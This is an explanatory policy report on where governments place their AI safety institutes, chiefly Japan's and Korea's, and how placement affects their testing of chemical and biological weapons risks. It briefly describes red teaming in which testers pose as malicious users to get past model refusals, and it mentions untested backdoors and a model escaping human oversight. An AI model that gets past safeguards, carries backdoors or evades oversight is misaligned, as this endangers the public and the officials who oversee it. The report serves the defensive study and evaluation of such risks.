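# Where governments place their AI safety institutes, and whether placement shapes their work on weapons risks

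## What an AI safety institute is and what its placement decides

An AI safety institute is a public body that studies and tests advanced AI models for a government. Its staff, mostly engineers and scientists, test models on many tasks, try to break the safeguards that developers build in, write guidance for industry and tell ministers what the newest systems can do. Official names vary, and several institutes share the abbreviations AISI or CAISI, so calling each one by its country is clearest.

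The idea began in Britain, where the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 to study the most capable AI systems. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, groups these three as a first wave. All three are government bodies with technical staff and a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, and none can regulate. Their main work is testing models, and they use the results in research, in standards and in cooperation with companies and other governments.

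The bodies that the EU, Singapore, Canada, Korea and France set up between 2024 and early 2025 fit the pattern less well. The EU's AI Office enforces a law. Singapore gave the job to an existing research centre, and France put more weight on innovation. In June 2026, Germany decided to set up an institute. By November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, counted ten other countries with bodies like Britain's.

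It is unusual for a single government body to do research, test companies' products and issue guidance, as CSIS, a Washington think tank, noted in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Laboratories, test houses and standards offices tend to answer to different ministries, so a government that wanted one body to do all of this work had no obvious place to put it. It sounds plausible that an institute's place in the state predicts both how much attention it gives to weapons and its ties to the diplomats who negotiate on them.

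### Weapons risks and weapons treaties

CBRN risks, or weapons risks for short, are the risks that AI helps someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Governments had such dangers in mind from the start. At Bletchley, they declared particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The British, American, Japanese and EU bodies have all expressed worry about chemical and biological risks, according to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the European think tank CFG. Expressing worry takes little effort, so testing is a better measure of attention.

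A weapons-risk evaluation tests whether a model gives meaningful help towards a CBRN weapon, or whether its safeguards hold. The cheapest version is an exam. Specialists write questions about, say, growing a pathogen or making a toxic compound, and score the model's answers. In October 2026 the AI company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark of chemistry risks, through a partnership with the US centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). In a more expensive design, two groups of people attempt the same task, one with the model and one with only ordinary internet searches, and evaluators compare how far each group gets. Exams are quick to repeat on every new model, but a high score may be weak evidence that a novice could do the work in a laboratory. Trials with people test this more directly, but they take months. To test safeguards, staff pose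 as malicious users and try to get past the model's refusals.

Pre-release access is a developer's agreement to let a government body test a model before the public can use it. If testers find a weakness in the safeguards, the developer can fix it before anyone exploits it. The depth of access also varies: some testers can only send questions through the interface that customers use, while others can examine a version without its final safety training, or look inside the model. According to *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, depth of access greatly affects how good an evaluation can be.

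Two treaties cover chemical and biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors, only a small support unit in Geneva. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and has an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. States send delegations to each treaty's meetings. A foreign ministry diplomat usually leads the delegation, and the advisers may include defence scientists, health officials or people who oversee the chemical industry. An AI safety institute can contribute by putting someone on the delegation or, more modestly, by briefing its members.

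### The four parts of placement

An institute's placement, meaning its position in the state, has four parts. The host body employs the staff and houses the work. The supervising ministry is responsible for the host body and can instruct it. The funder provides the institute's money. The steering group consists of the officials who decide priorities, some of whom may come from other ministries.

An institute can sit under more than one part of government, as Japan's does. CFG lists the Japanese institute's parent as the Information-technology Promotion Agency. Araujo and colleagues, writing in the same year, put it under the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, a policy council in the Cabinet Office. Neither is wrong, because the agency hosts the institute and answers to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, while officials from many ministries steer the institute through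 a council that the Cabinet Office convenes. Listing the institute only under the industry ministry leaves out this steering role, through which the security and foreign ministries could have a say.

As founded, the six bodies had the following placements.

| Institute | Host body | Supervising ministry | Funder | Steering group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | Central government, through the agency's budget | Council of ministries, convened by the Cabinet Office |
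| Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government laboratory | Ministry of Science and ICT | Science ministry | Science ministry |
| Canada | Industry department, with research at CIFAR (a research charity) and the National Research Council | Industry department | Federal budget | Industry department for government projects; CIFAR for independent research |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | Digital ministry, through its media and communications authority | The same authority and the National Research Foundation | The same authority |
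| France | No single host; four existing technical bodies share the work | Prime minister's office and economy ministry | Mainly the members' own budgets | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate |
| EU | The European Commission's digital directorate, DG Connect | European Commission | EU budget | European Commission, with advice from a board of member states |

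France is the only one of the six where a security body shares the lead. Science, industry or digital officials hold most of the other positions, so the six differ little in whether defence officials are in charge. The rest differ in subtler ways. For example, a government laboratory can hold secrets that a university centre cannot, and a regulator has powers that neither has.

The placements of the UK institute and the US centre have both shifted. The UK institute was part of the science department until July 2026, when the government broke up that department and gave responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). For months afterwards, the old department was still named on the website of the AI Security Institute, as the UK body has called itself since February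 2025. The institute has over a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. The US centre is part of the Commerce Department, under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Commerce Department still formally supervises the centre, but the commerce secretary invited two White House officials to help manage it in about April 2026, and by October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior people to the White House, according to press accounts relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

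### How placement could matter

Political scientists have long argued that an agency's position affects its conduct. The informal version is Miles's law, "where you stand depends on where you sit," named after the American budget official Rufus Miles. In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), Terry Moe argued that an agency's structure is a political settlement, which the agency's opponents help to write and use to limit what it can do. David Lewis, in *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), studied American agencies created after 1946 and found that when Congress distrusts the president, it tends to make new agencies harder for the president to control. This work gives a reason to expect placement to affect conduct. But if founders choose an agency's home to suit their aims, both the home and the later conduct may follow from those aims.

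The US centre fits this literature well, because the executive created it and can easily rearrange it. In October 2024, according to CSIS, large AI companies were asking Congress to give the institute a basis in law. It has changed its name twice since then, and its staff now report informally to a different part of the government.

Placement could affect an institute's work on weapons because a ministry assigns tasks that suit its own responsibilities, and a host body brings its own habits and expertise. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) describes a body that began as a "nucleus" drawn from the federal cybersecurity office and the federal network regulator. The National Security Council made the founding decision, but the decision seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity, so the involvement of senior security officials did not by itself add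 biology or chemistry to the institute's work. Proposals for the permanent institute add chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, but the work started in areas the hosts already knew.

A government can also give a mandate to an agency other than its safety institute. In June 2026 the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* called for a classified process to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models. It gave the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The Commerce Department, through NIST, has only a consulting role. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered", and the government then asks developers for up to 30 days with those models before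 trusted partners get them. The order deals with hacking, not CBRN weapons, but a government could assign biological testing in the same way. An institute in a civilian ministry would then appear to neglect a risk that another part of its government was testing.

Placement also affects an institute's funding and staffing. Evaluating weapons risks requires microbiologists, toxicologists and nuclear specialists as well as programmers, and the host body's pay scales and hiring rules determine whether an institute can recruit them. Pralle and colleagues raise the option of making the German institute a state-owned limited company, partly for reasons of pay and flexibility. The UK institute operated as a kind of start-up inside a ministry and hired well despite paying less than industry. Universities and research councils distribute money through calls for proposals, and academics propose work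 that they can publish. A study of how much a model helps with a nerve agent is hard to publish in useful detail, so a programme hosted by one of these bodies may drift away from weapons without anyone deciding that it should.

The host body probably matters most through its effect on access to secret information. *AI Safety Institutes* notes that only government bodies with authority to handle sensitive information can carry out certain national-security evaluations. Writing a good test of weapons knowledge requires knowing which facts are dangerous, and the test's answers are themselves hazardous. That expertise is concentrated in places such as Porton Down, the British defence laboratory, or the American nuclear weapons laboratories. A university centre with foreign students and open buildings will struggle to do such work on its own premises, but it can work with agencies that have the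 expertise. In November 2024 the US institute, then as now in the Commerce Department, formed a taskforce on national-security testing with the defence and energy departments and other agencies, and the UK institute has worked with the defence ministry's science laboratory. A civilian institute therefore doesn't necessarily lack access, though its access depends on its partners' goodwill and priorities.

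Placement may also affect developers' willingness to share models. One argument is that companies confide more readily in a body that cannot punish them. German interest groups have used it to ask for an institute separate from the regulators, and Pralle and colleagues report that the government intends a purely non-regulatory mandate. On the other side, Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, a summary of the study by Araujo and colleagues, notes that government status helps institutes get access to models and gives them leverage over companies that are unwilling to comply. The EU's AI Office can demand access by law. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, credits the UK institute with more pre-release access than any other independent body, but warns that closeness to industry brings a risk of capture and makes enforcement less appealing. Competence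 may matter more than any of these factors. Some laboratories told CFG that they worked with the UK institute because it did the best work. This evidence is anecdotal, but it comes from the companies that decide who gets access.

Lastly, placement affects how easily an institute's findings reach diplomats. Suppose an institute learns that a new model can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a toxin. For this to influence a treaty meeting, the institute must report it to someone allowed to read it, that person must pass it to the foreign ministry, and the ministry must think it worth putting in a brief. Each step is easier where a routine already exists, as it does when the foreign ministry sits on the institute's steering group. An institute two levels down in a research laboratory has to send its result up through the laboratory and the science ministry before it can reach the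 diplomats. The CWC, unlike the BWC, obliges every member state to name a national authority, and several states have put theirs in a trade or industry ministry because the treaty makes chemical companies declare certain activities. An institute under an industry ministry could therefore be closer to the CWC than one under a science ministry, but no closer to the BWC.

An individual's position can shorten an institute's route to the head of government. In September 2026 the UK government named Jade Leung both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Two months later the institute's directors wrote directly to the prime minister and published the letter (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*,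 2026). Few laboratory directors in a science ministry could do that. But closeness to power can also keep findings from being published. The US centre has stopped publishing its research, and critics told ABC News they feared the White House could alter or mute results, including those on bioweapons. Others expect the same closeness to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. When an institute stops publishing, diplomats who used to read its reports have to rely on private channels, which makes the steering group more important.

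### Rival explanations

Factors other than placement, most obviously budget, could produce the same differences between institutes. Trials with human participants, secure computers and specialist staff are expensive. In 2024 the UK institute had about £100 million in funding, Canada's had C$50 million over five years, and the US institute had $10 million for the year. An institute with little money may do little work on weapons because it can do little work overall. But budget cannot explain all the differences, since the US centre has remained small and still produced a chemistry benchmark through a partnership with a company.

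A second rival explanation is the presence of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. A government with such companies at home has more models to test and more ways to persuade the companies. It can also interfere with other countries' testing. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the UK institute, to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request lapsed in October, as reported in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), after an interruption that Cavanaugh and Camilleri put at 17 days. By then the British government had already announced the institute's move to the Cabinet Office, about as central a position as a British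 public body can have, but this did not protect its access to the models. For institutes in countries without leading developers, the US government's attitude may matter more than anything their own ministries decide.

An institute's legal powers are also separate from its placement. The UK institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model, under the Cabinet Office or any other department, unless Parliament legislates. The EU's AI Office can request information and impose sanctions because the AI Act gives it those powers. If the AI Office does examine weapons risks closely, the cause is more likely to be the Act than the office's place in a digital directorate.

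Allies also influence what an institute works on. Institutes share methods and run tests together, and a small one may take up biology because a partner asked for help, or leave it alone because a partner already covers it. *AI Safety Institutes* raises the possibility that countries will divide the work by theme. If they do, an institute could lack a programme on weapons risks because its government agreed to leave that work to others, and its supervising ministry would have little to do with it.

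Six institutes are too few to separate all these causes by counting, especially since some causes occur together. The EU body, for example, is a regulator, holds legal powers and is part of a digital directorate. The details of particular cases are more informative, such as who asked for a weapons test, which budget paid for it, who had the clearance to run it and who received the result. Changes over time also help. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on strains in AI governance, traces how the UK institute's mandate narrowed from AI safety in general to national security, a shift that its new name made official in February 2025. A change of ministry cannot explain that shift, because the institute was still in the science department and did not move to the Cabinet Office until seventeen months later.

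## Japan's institute in an industry ministry agency

Japan's institute opened in February 2024 within an agency of the industry ministry. The defence and foreign ministries have sat on the council that oversees it from the start, but most of its publications are advice for companies. In 2026 the government examined why the institute did so little on national security and began planning changes to its budget, staff and place in government.

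### Who directs the institute

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida ordered the institute's creation in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit. Its secretariat works inside the Innovation Platform Agency (IPA), a public agency that runs Japan's examinations for IT engineers and collects reports of software flaws. The IPA's English name was the Information-technology Promotion Agency until 2026, and its Japanese name has not changed. The institute's slides from July (J-AISI, 2026) list the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Digital Agency as the secretariat's supervisors. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo.

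Two committees connect the secretariat to the rest of the government. METI described them in its January 2026 spending plan for strengthening the institute, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026). The council, made up of directors-general from the ministries, works out government policy on AI safety, and the Cabinet Office serves as its secretariat. Murakami chairs the steering committee, where lower-ranking officials, at the level of a division head, and the institute's research partners deliberate on the institute's operations. The institute receives policy from the council and reports its plans and results back to it.

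The council began with ten ministries and offices, including the foreign and defence ministries, the police and the National Security Secretariat, which serves Japan's National Security Council. The health, agriculture and transport ministries, whose sectors use AI, joined later. That makes thirteen, though the institute counts twelve because it treats the National Security Secretariat and the National Cybersecurity Office as one member. Five research bodies also take part: the IPA itself, the science institute RIKEN, and national institutes for industrial technology, communications and informatics.

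A seat on the council lets a ministry raise subjects and hear about the institute's work, but not decide what its staff do next. Funding is a better guide to who influences that. Money for strengthening the institute comes from the Cabinet Office's budget and goes to METI, which passes it to the IPA as an operating grant. The IPA then contracts work out to companies. The Cabinet Office and METI therefore have more say than the other members, and METI's plan reads like an industry ministry's document. Its stated aim is to raise private investment in AI. The planned work includes a guide to AI agents, a tool for testing them, three datasets, a program for evaluating models and a design for a certification scheme. The plan also lists eight categories of benchmark, ranging from bias and false information to robotics, and none is about weapons. The defence ministry may have asked for something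 different in private, but the plan shows no visible effect of its seat on the council.

The number of bodies involved also causes problems. In its annual report, *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the institute describes itself as a "virtual organization" whose members follow different rules for handling information. It adds that its layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. These problems are a nuisance when producing a guide to data quality, but they could be a serious obstacle to weapons work, because staff would need common rules on who may see a dangerous result before they could produce one.

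### Guides for companies

The institute defines AI safety as a state in which fairness, privacy, security and transparency are maintained. Security here means protection against flaws in AI systems and attacks on them, which is narrower than national security. The institute's annual report notes that countries differ on the scope of AI safety, and that the United States has widened it to include national security.

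Its publications follow that definition. The two main guides cover what companies should check in an AI system and how to attack their own systems to find weaknesses, a practice known as red teaming. The institute revised both in March 2025, and in September it released a free software tool that turns their advice into tests. About ten companies then joined a task force to suggest improvements to the tool. Other guides cover data quality, AI incidents and the appointment of a chief AI officer. A catalogue of known attacks comes closest to security work, but it covers only attacks on AI systems themselves.

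More than 30 organisations have joined the institute's working groups on robotics, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment (checking products against standards). Its staff also help to write international standards, work with METI to run the study group behind the government's AI guidelines for business, and take part in joint tests with the international network of institutes. The annual report lists no test or guide devoted to chemical or biological weapons.

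The software tool could still be relevant to weapons risks. A set of harmful requests may include questions about poisons or explosives, and a tester can count how often a model refuses them. But that count is a poor measure of how much the model could help someone who gets past its safeguards. Measuring that takes specialists in chemistry and biology, and no such expertise appears in the tasks of the institute's teams. In March 2026 the institute had six teams, for strategy, frameworks, technology, security, standards and practical use. By July it had merged them into three: strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security.

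### The Cabinet Office's assessment

On 7 April 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office presented a draft paper on strengthening the institute to a committee of officials. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026) frankly describes the institute's weaknesses. It lists 31 staff, including people who also hold posts at the IPA or RIKEN, compared with more than 200 at the British institute. It lists a budget of 380 million yen (about $2.5 million at the paper's exchange rates) from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024.

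The Cabinet Office found that the institute lacked the people and equipment to build evaluation tools or evaluate models itself, as its counterparts abroad do. Japan's national laboratories had relevant knowledge, but the institute used their results without directing their work. For example, the informatics institute made a dataset for checking Japanese-language answers, and the safety institute supplied it to other countries under its own name. The safety institute also published a tool for detecting harmful output that NEC and other contractors had built.

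On national security and cybersecurity, officials reported that the institute was not testing models for deliberate malfunction or attempts to steer users' thinking, and was not looking for backdoors (hidden ways to control a system). These tests concern what a foreign or compromised model might do to Japan. The Cabinet Office did not list help with chemical or biological weapons, a different danger, among the missing analyses. The finding shows that national-security analysis was absent, but not that officials had already identified a gap on weapons.

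The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of people and money, which it said had left the institute producing only guides for companies. An earlier version of the assessment, in *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*, a response to proposals from the governing Liberal Democratic Party, had used the shortage to explain the reliance on guides but listed the missing security analysis separately, without giving a cause. By April, officials were presenting the shortage as the cause of all the listed weaknesses. The change may be only editorial, but neither version offers evidence that the institute tried to do security work and lacked the resources.

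The explanation is plausible up to a point. An office of 31 people, some of them shared, could not run long laboratory trials with volunteers. But it could have written a small exam on toxic chemistry with help from its partner RIKEN, which employs many biologists and chemists. According to the Cabinet Office's own comparison, the US centre had about 30 staff in 2024, and it made agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. The US centre had roughly four times the money, and the developers were in the same country, so the comparison isn't a fair test of placement. But it does suggest that an institute with 30 staff can do more than write guides.

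The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 provided 8.8 billion yen (nearly $60 million) to strengthen the institute, about 23 times the earlier sum. The Cabinet Office planned to spend it on methods for checking Japanese-language output, guides and tools for AI agents, and safety research on robots that work alongside people. It also planned a study to prepare for testing advanced models before release, which would need a dedicated test facility. The extra money therefore moved the institute towards evaluating models itself, including their security. The first spending list did not include biology or chemistry, which suggests that the institute's focus depended on priorities as well as funding. Those priorities, mainly cyberattacks and industry, came from politicians and the Cabinet Office as much as from METI.

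### The planned reform

On 19 December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told her ministers to aim for an institute of 200 people, modelled on Britain's, and to gather staff from every ministry, universities and industry. She gave the task to the minister for AI strategy, Kimi Onoda, and the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa. On the same day a Liberal Democratic Party subcommittee called for 60 staff as a first step and for pay above civil service rates. The subcommittee wanted developers around the world to commission the institute to test their models before release. It also wanted better evaluation of cybersecurity, but did not single out biological or chemical risks.

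Officials then turned to secondments, in which ministries lend staff to the institute for a year or two. The April paper lists 13 posts, though the number was still under negotiation. Five people would work on guidelines and standards for fields such as healthcare, robotics and finance, and three would run the organisation. Three would work on AI security and national security, and two on international coordination and a survey of how people use AI. The posts are for mid-ranking officials, and the Cabinet Office wanted them filled between April and July 2026. The three security staff could improve contact with the security ministries, but they could not carry out weapons-risk evaluations unless specialists elsewhere did most of the technical work.

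The Cabinet Office seems to recognise this. It wants the institute to develop its national-security work in consultation with the cybersecurity office, the defence ministry and the police. It also proposes to protect information through Japan's security clearance system, which could ease the problem of working with partners that have different rules. The institute would pass reports of AI incidents to the defence ministry and the National Security Secretariat, among others, so some of the council's members would then receive findings regularly. The foreign ministry's place is less clear. During the consultations, one participant worried that Japan had no forum for deciding its international position on AI safety, even though the ministry had held a seat for two years.

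The party subcommittee proposed making the Cabinet Office a co-supervisor of the institute, which would change the institute's placement. This would make the Cabinet Office formally responsible for the institute's work, and the subcommittee also wanted regular operating grants from both the Cabinet Office and METI. The institute has so far relied heavily on supplementary budgets, which make it difficult to hire specialists for the long term. Co-supervision requires a law, and in April the Cabinet Office said only that the government should consider the change during the spring.

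The same paper sets out a three-year roadmap, under which the institute would have 60 staff in fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, and 100 by fiscal 2028. The second figure is half the prime minister's target, for which she set no date. The institute would also build a facility for evaluating models and begin to use it. One line of the roadmap lists what it would evaluate: the manufacture of chemical and biological weapons, deepfakes, copyright infringement and similar problems.

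This roadmap item is the clearest sign that weapons risks have entered the Japanese institute's work programme, but the evidence is weak. Deepfakes and copyright require very different skills from toxicology, so grouping them gives little indication of how officials expect the work to proceed. The roadmap names no laboratory to supply the expertise and gives the item no budget. Nuclear and radiological weapons are absent. Elsewhere, however, the paper commits the institute to assessing whether new models are suited to high-impact misuse, starting with products from companies that have signed cooperation agreements with it. Anthropic signed one in October 2025. It covers sharing information on evaluations, developing tools and benchmarks for models' capabilities and risks, and discussing future technology. The published summary does not mention pre-release access.

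### Progress by December 2026

Plans for the reform had advanced faster than changes at the institute. It still had about 30 staff in March 2026, before the deadline for reaching 60. In July the secretariat was still under METI and the Digital Agency, so the Cabinet Office had not become a supervisor by then.

The government revised its AI Basic Plan, the national strategy that the AI law requires. The first version, which the cabinet approved in December 2025, promised to double the institute's staff quickly. Within six months officials had drafted a revision with advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The draft stressed cyberattacks and proposed closer cooperation with foreign agencies and developers against misuse. On 10 July the AI strategy headquarters, which consists of the whole cabinet,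 settled the draft of the second plan. At that meeting, Takaichi said the government would review the AI law and strengthen the institute so that the state could evaluate high-performance AI, as the prime minister's office reported in *人工知能戦略本部* (2026). She named only one form of misuse, cyberattacks.

Separately, on 24 August the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, announced an action plan against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) terrorism. The prime minister's office published his instructions in *ＣＢＲＮＥテロ対策会議* (2026). The plan creates an expert panel to advise the government during an attack. It also sets up a meeting of ministries to gather and analyse information on these threats and on technologies that could make them worse. AI could clearly be one of those technologies, but Kihara did not mention the AI safety institute. If the new meeting takes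 up AI, it could become the first body to regularly request weapons-risk evaluations from the institute, or it could rely on the police and the defence ministry and leave the institute to work on software.

The planned revision of the AI law may settle part of this. The current law, in full force since September 2025, lets the government study AI, investigate cases where AI has violated people's rights, and offer guidance and advice, but it carries no penalties. A Cabinet Office working group under the law professor George Shishido began reconsidering the law on 28 October 2026. At its second meeting, on 11 November, the group asked six companies about risks including cyberattacks and CBRNE terrorism, and had the institute's future role on its agenda, according to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026).

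A week later, *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026), from the same outlet, described the group's outline. Providers of highly capable AI would have to take safety measures against a narrow set of dangers: misuse for cyberattacks or CBRNE terrorism, and unexpected behaviour that causes serious disruption. They would also have to report serious harm and supply information on request. The government could recommend measures and then order them, but it would punish companies only for defying its information requests or orders. The rules would also cover foreign services with a certain level of use in Japan. The group justified the new powers partly on the grounds that some companies had declined to cooperate with earlier government inquiries.

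The outline also says that the law should expand the institute's role, without saying how far. If the institute could use compulsory reports, its weapons work would depend less on developers' goodwill. Anthropic supported binding rules for the most advanced developers, but wanted a single evaluation of a model to count in every country. That would save effort, though it might leave Japan relying on British or American findings about weapons. Google asked the government not to impose duties that apply before a model's release, which would keep pre-release testing voluntary.

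The outline does not set a capability threshold, the size of any penalty or a date for a bill. The government expects to work out its AI governance measures after the New Year, according to *AI・デジタル改革推進会議が初会合* (Akinai, 2026). The institute's roadmap includes an item on chemical and biological risks, but the institute has no power to make a developer hand over a model for testing until parliament passes a new law.

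## Korea's institute in a government research laboratory

Science officials run Korea's institute, and no defence or security ministry has a formal role in overseeing it. It has still gone further on weapons risks than Japan's institute, whose council has included the defence ministry from the start. The Korean staff test whether models give out dangerous biological information, and in 2025 and 2026 they held two four-day meetings with American national laboratories. But they have published almost nothing about the results, and by August 2026 they had not tested any model before its release.

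### A unit of an electronics laboratory

The institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government laboratory under the Ministry of Science and ICT, hosts it. ETRI lists the institute among its research units, alongside laboratories for AI computing, telecommunications and virtual reality. Job applicants to the institute use ETRI's recruitment site, according to Korea AISI's *AISI Career* page.

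Korea hosted the second AI safety summit in May 2024, and the institute presents its work as following the declaration governments made there. A week before the institute opened, Korea and nine other members founded the international network in San Francisco. On the institute's first day, 24 companies and institutions formed a consortium around it. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reports that the institute's director stressed that it was not a regulator and would not hinder companies expanding abroad. It also reports that the tie to ETRI had brought limits, including too few people for international work.

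The institute's legal basis came later, in the AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed on 26 December 2024 and which took effect in January 2026, according to the OECD. Article 12, which Kim's 2025 conference slides reproduce, allows but does not require the science minister to operate an AI safety institute to protect people's lives, bodies and property from AI risks and to maintain public trust. The institute's six duties are to define and analyse risks, study policy, research evaluation methods, research safety technology and standards, cooperate internationally, and support the safety of AI systems under another article of the Act. The list does not mention weapons, though the first duty is broad enough to cover them, and it includes no power to demand a model from a developer.

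The Act does not apply to uses of AI in defence and national security. This probably doesn't stop the institute from checking whether a commercial chatbot could help a terrorist, since such a chatbot is not a defence system. But the exemption reflects a division of labour within the government. In March 2025 the government launched a separate group on AI and national security, which the National Security Office directs and the National Intelligence Service coordinates. Sunha Bae and So Jeong Kim described this arrangement in CSIS's *AI Security Strategy and South Korea’s Challenges* and found the ministries' roles ambiguous. They doubted that the safety institute could look deeply at security risks alongside its other duties, and suggested that Korea consider a separate institution for national-security threats. If the government created one, weapons-risk evaluation could move away from the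 science ministry, much as the White House gave cyber testing to agencies outside the Commerce Department.

The institute had only 14 staff in about mid-2025, when Bae and Kim were writing. It has since grown, and about 30 of its researchers attended the January 2026 meeting with the Americans, but few of them test models. In September 2026 the evaluation office had seven people, six who did technical testing and one who worked on law and norms. Kim Dong-won (2026) reported these figures, which the lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon had obtained from the ministry and the institute, in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, an article for the news site ZDNet Korea.

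The institute's budget for 2026 was 8.9 billion won, or about $6 million. That is more than twice what Japan's institute received for fiscal 2024, but about a ninth of what Japan has since provided. By Lee's figures, the British institute's budget was nearly 14 times Korea's. The Korean institute had five servers with the specialised processors that run AI models, two of which it rented from a commercial cloud provider.

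Lee's office argued that this equipment was not enough to properly test the largest models, or models without safeguards. Testing models without safeguards matters particularly for weapons risks, because a model may refuse questions that it is able to answer.

### How weapons entered the institute's work

Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* publicly lists two examples of risks that the institute thinks the state should manage: a model that could support the development, production or acquisition of chemical or biological weapons, and a model that could escape human oversight. The list omits nuclear and radiological weapons, although the institute's later meetings covered them. The institute attributes both examples to global discussions, so the list is weak evidence that anyone in the Korean government asked for work on weapons.

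Korea AISI's *AI Safety Policy* also lists "national security risk response" among the institute's tasks. Staff are to collect and analyse information on AI risks to national security, assess the weaknesses that AI creates in national infrastructure and develop countermeasures. The mention of infrastructure suggests that the drafters were thinking more of power grids and computer networks than of toxins. Even so, the task gives staff an explicit reason to work with security agencies, which Article 12 does not. Japan's institute defined security as the protection of AI systems themselves, so its staff had no comparable basis for such work.

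Kim's slides also borrow heavily from foreign sources. They treat information about weapons of mass destruction as a form of malicious use, following the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that came out of the Bletchley summit. They also reproduce a classification by the American standards institute NIST that begins with CBRN information. The Korean contribution is a "risk map", which links causes of harm, such as a malicious user or an AI system acting on its own, to consequences in areas such as health, the economy and defence. One label on the map is "ministry in charge", which suggests that the institute had at least considered which part of the government should respond to each risk.

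A diagram in the slides shows roughly where findings go. Specialists and automated tools run separate tests, and staff combine the results into a safety report, some of which stays confidential. Developers receive recommendations for improving their models. The government appears only as one of many users of AI, along with companies and the public, who receive safety information. If a test found that a model could help someone make a weapon, officials would presumably want to know faster than that, but the diagram shows no separate route to the security or foreign ministries.

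### Two meetings with the United States

The US State Department supported the first meeting, which took place in Livermore, California, from 25 to 28 August 2025. The meeting brought the Korean institute together with two US Department of Energy laboratories: Lawrence Livermore, which designs nuclear weapons, and Pacific Northwest. Specialists from the US centre and from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, presented analyses of current threats. Korea AISI's *미국 리버모어에서 열린 CBRN AI 안보 리스크 국제 협력* (2025) gives no attendance figure.

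Participants discussed how someone might misuse a language model in a chemical or biological attack and how to reduce that danger. They compared ways of evaluating models, practised red teaming and took part in hacking exercises. They also discussed research on translation, to which a Korean partner can contribute. Kim pointed out in a November 2026 interview with ZDNet Korea that the same model can give safer answers in one language than in another. A test in English may therefore miss a weakness that a Korean speaker could exploit.

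The two sides planned to meet again in Korea that November, but the meeting was delayed until 26–29 January 2026. This time the State Department convened the meeting, which the institute hosted at its Pangyo offices. About 30 of the institute's researchers took part. The 11 American participants came from the State Department, the same two laboratories and the US centre, according to Korea AISI's *인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026).

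The early sessions in Pangyo examined how AI could help weapons spread, especially biological weapons. Experts from the American laboratories then led sessions on the use of AI in chemical and biological research. Testing in this area is difficult because knowledge that speeds up work on a vaccine may also help someone make a weapon. Participants went through case studies and discussed how to benchmark and red-team models. They agreed on the need for common technical baselines so that institutions in different countries could compare and share results.

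The Korean researchers presented their risk map and three lines of technical work:

- They evaluate AI agents in sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments where an agent can take actions without affecting real systems. The aim is to observe what a model does over a series of steps, as well as what it writes.
- They generate test questions on CBRN subjects automatically. This lets a small team check a model's safeguards against many more requests than its members could write by hand.
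- They are building software to run benchmarks and red-teaming exercises on a large scale, so that they can repeat the same tests on new models.

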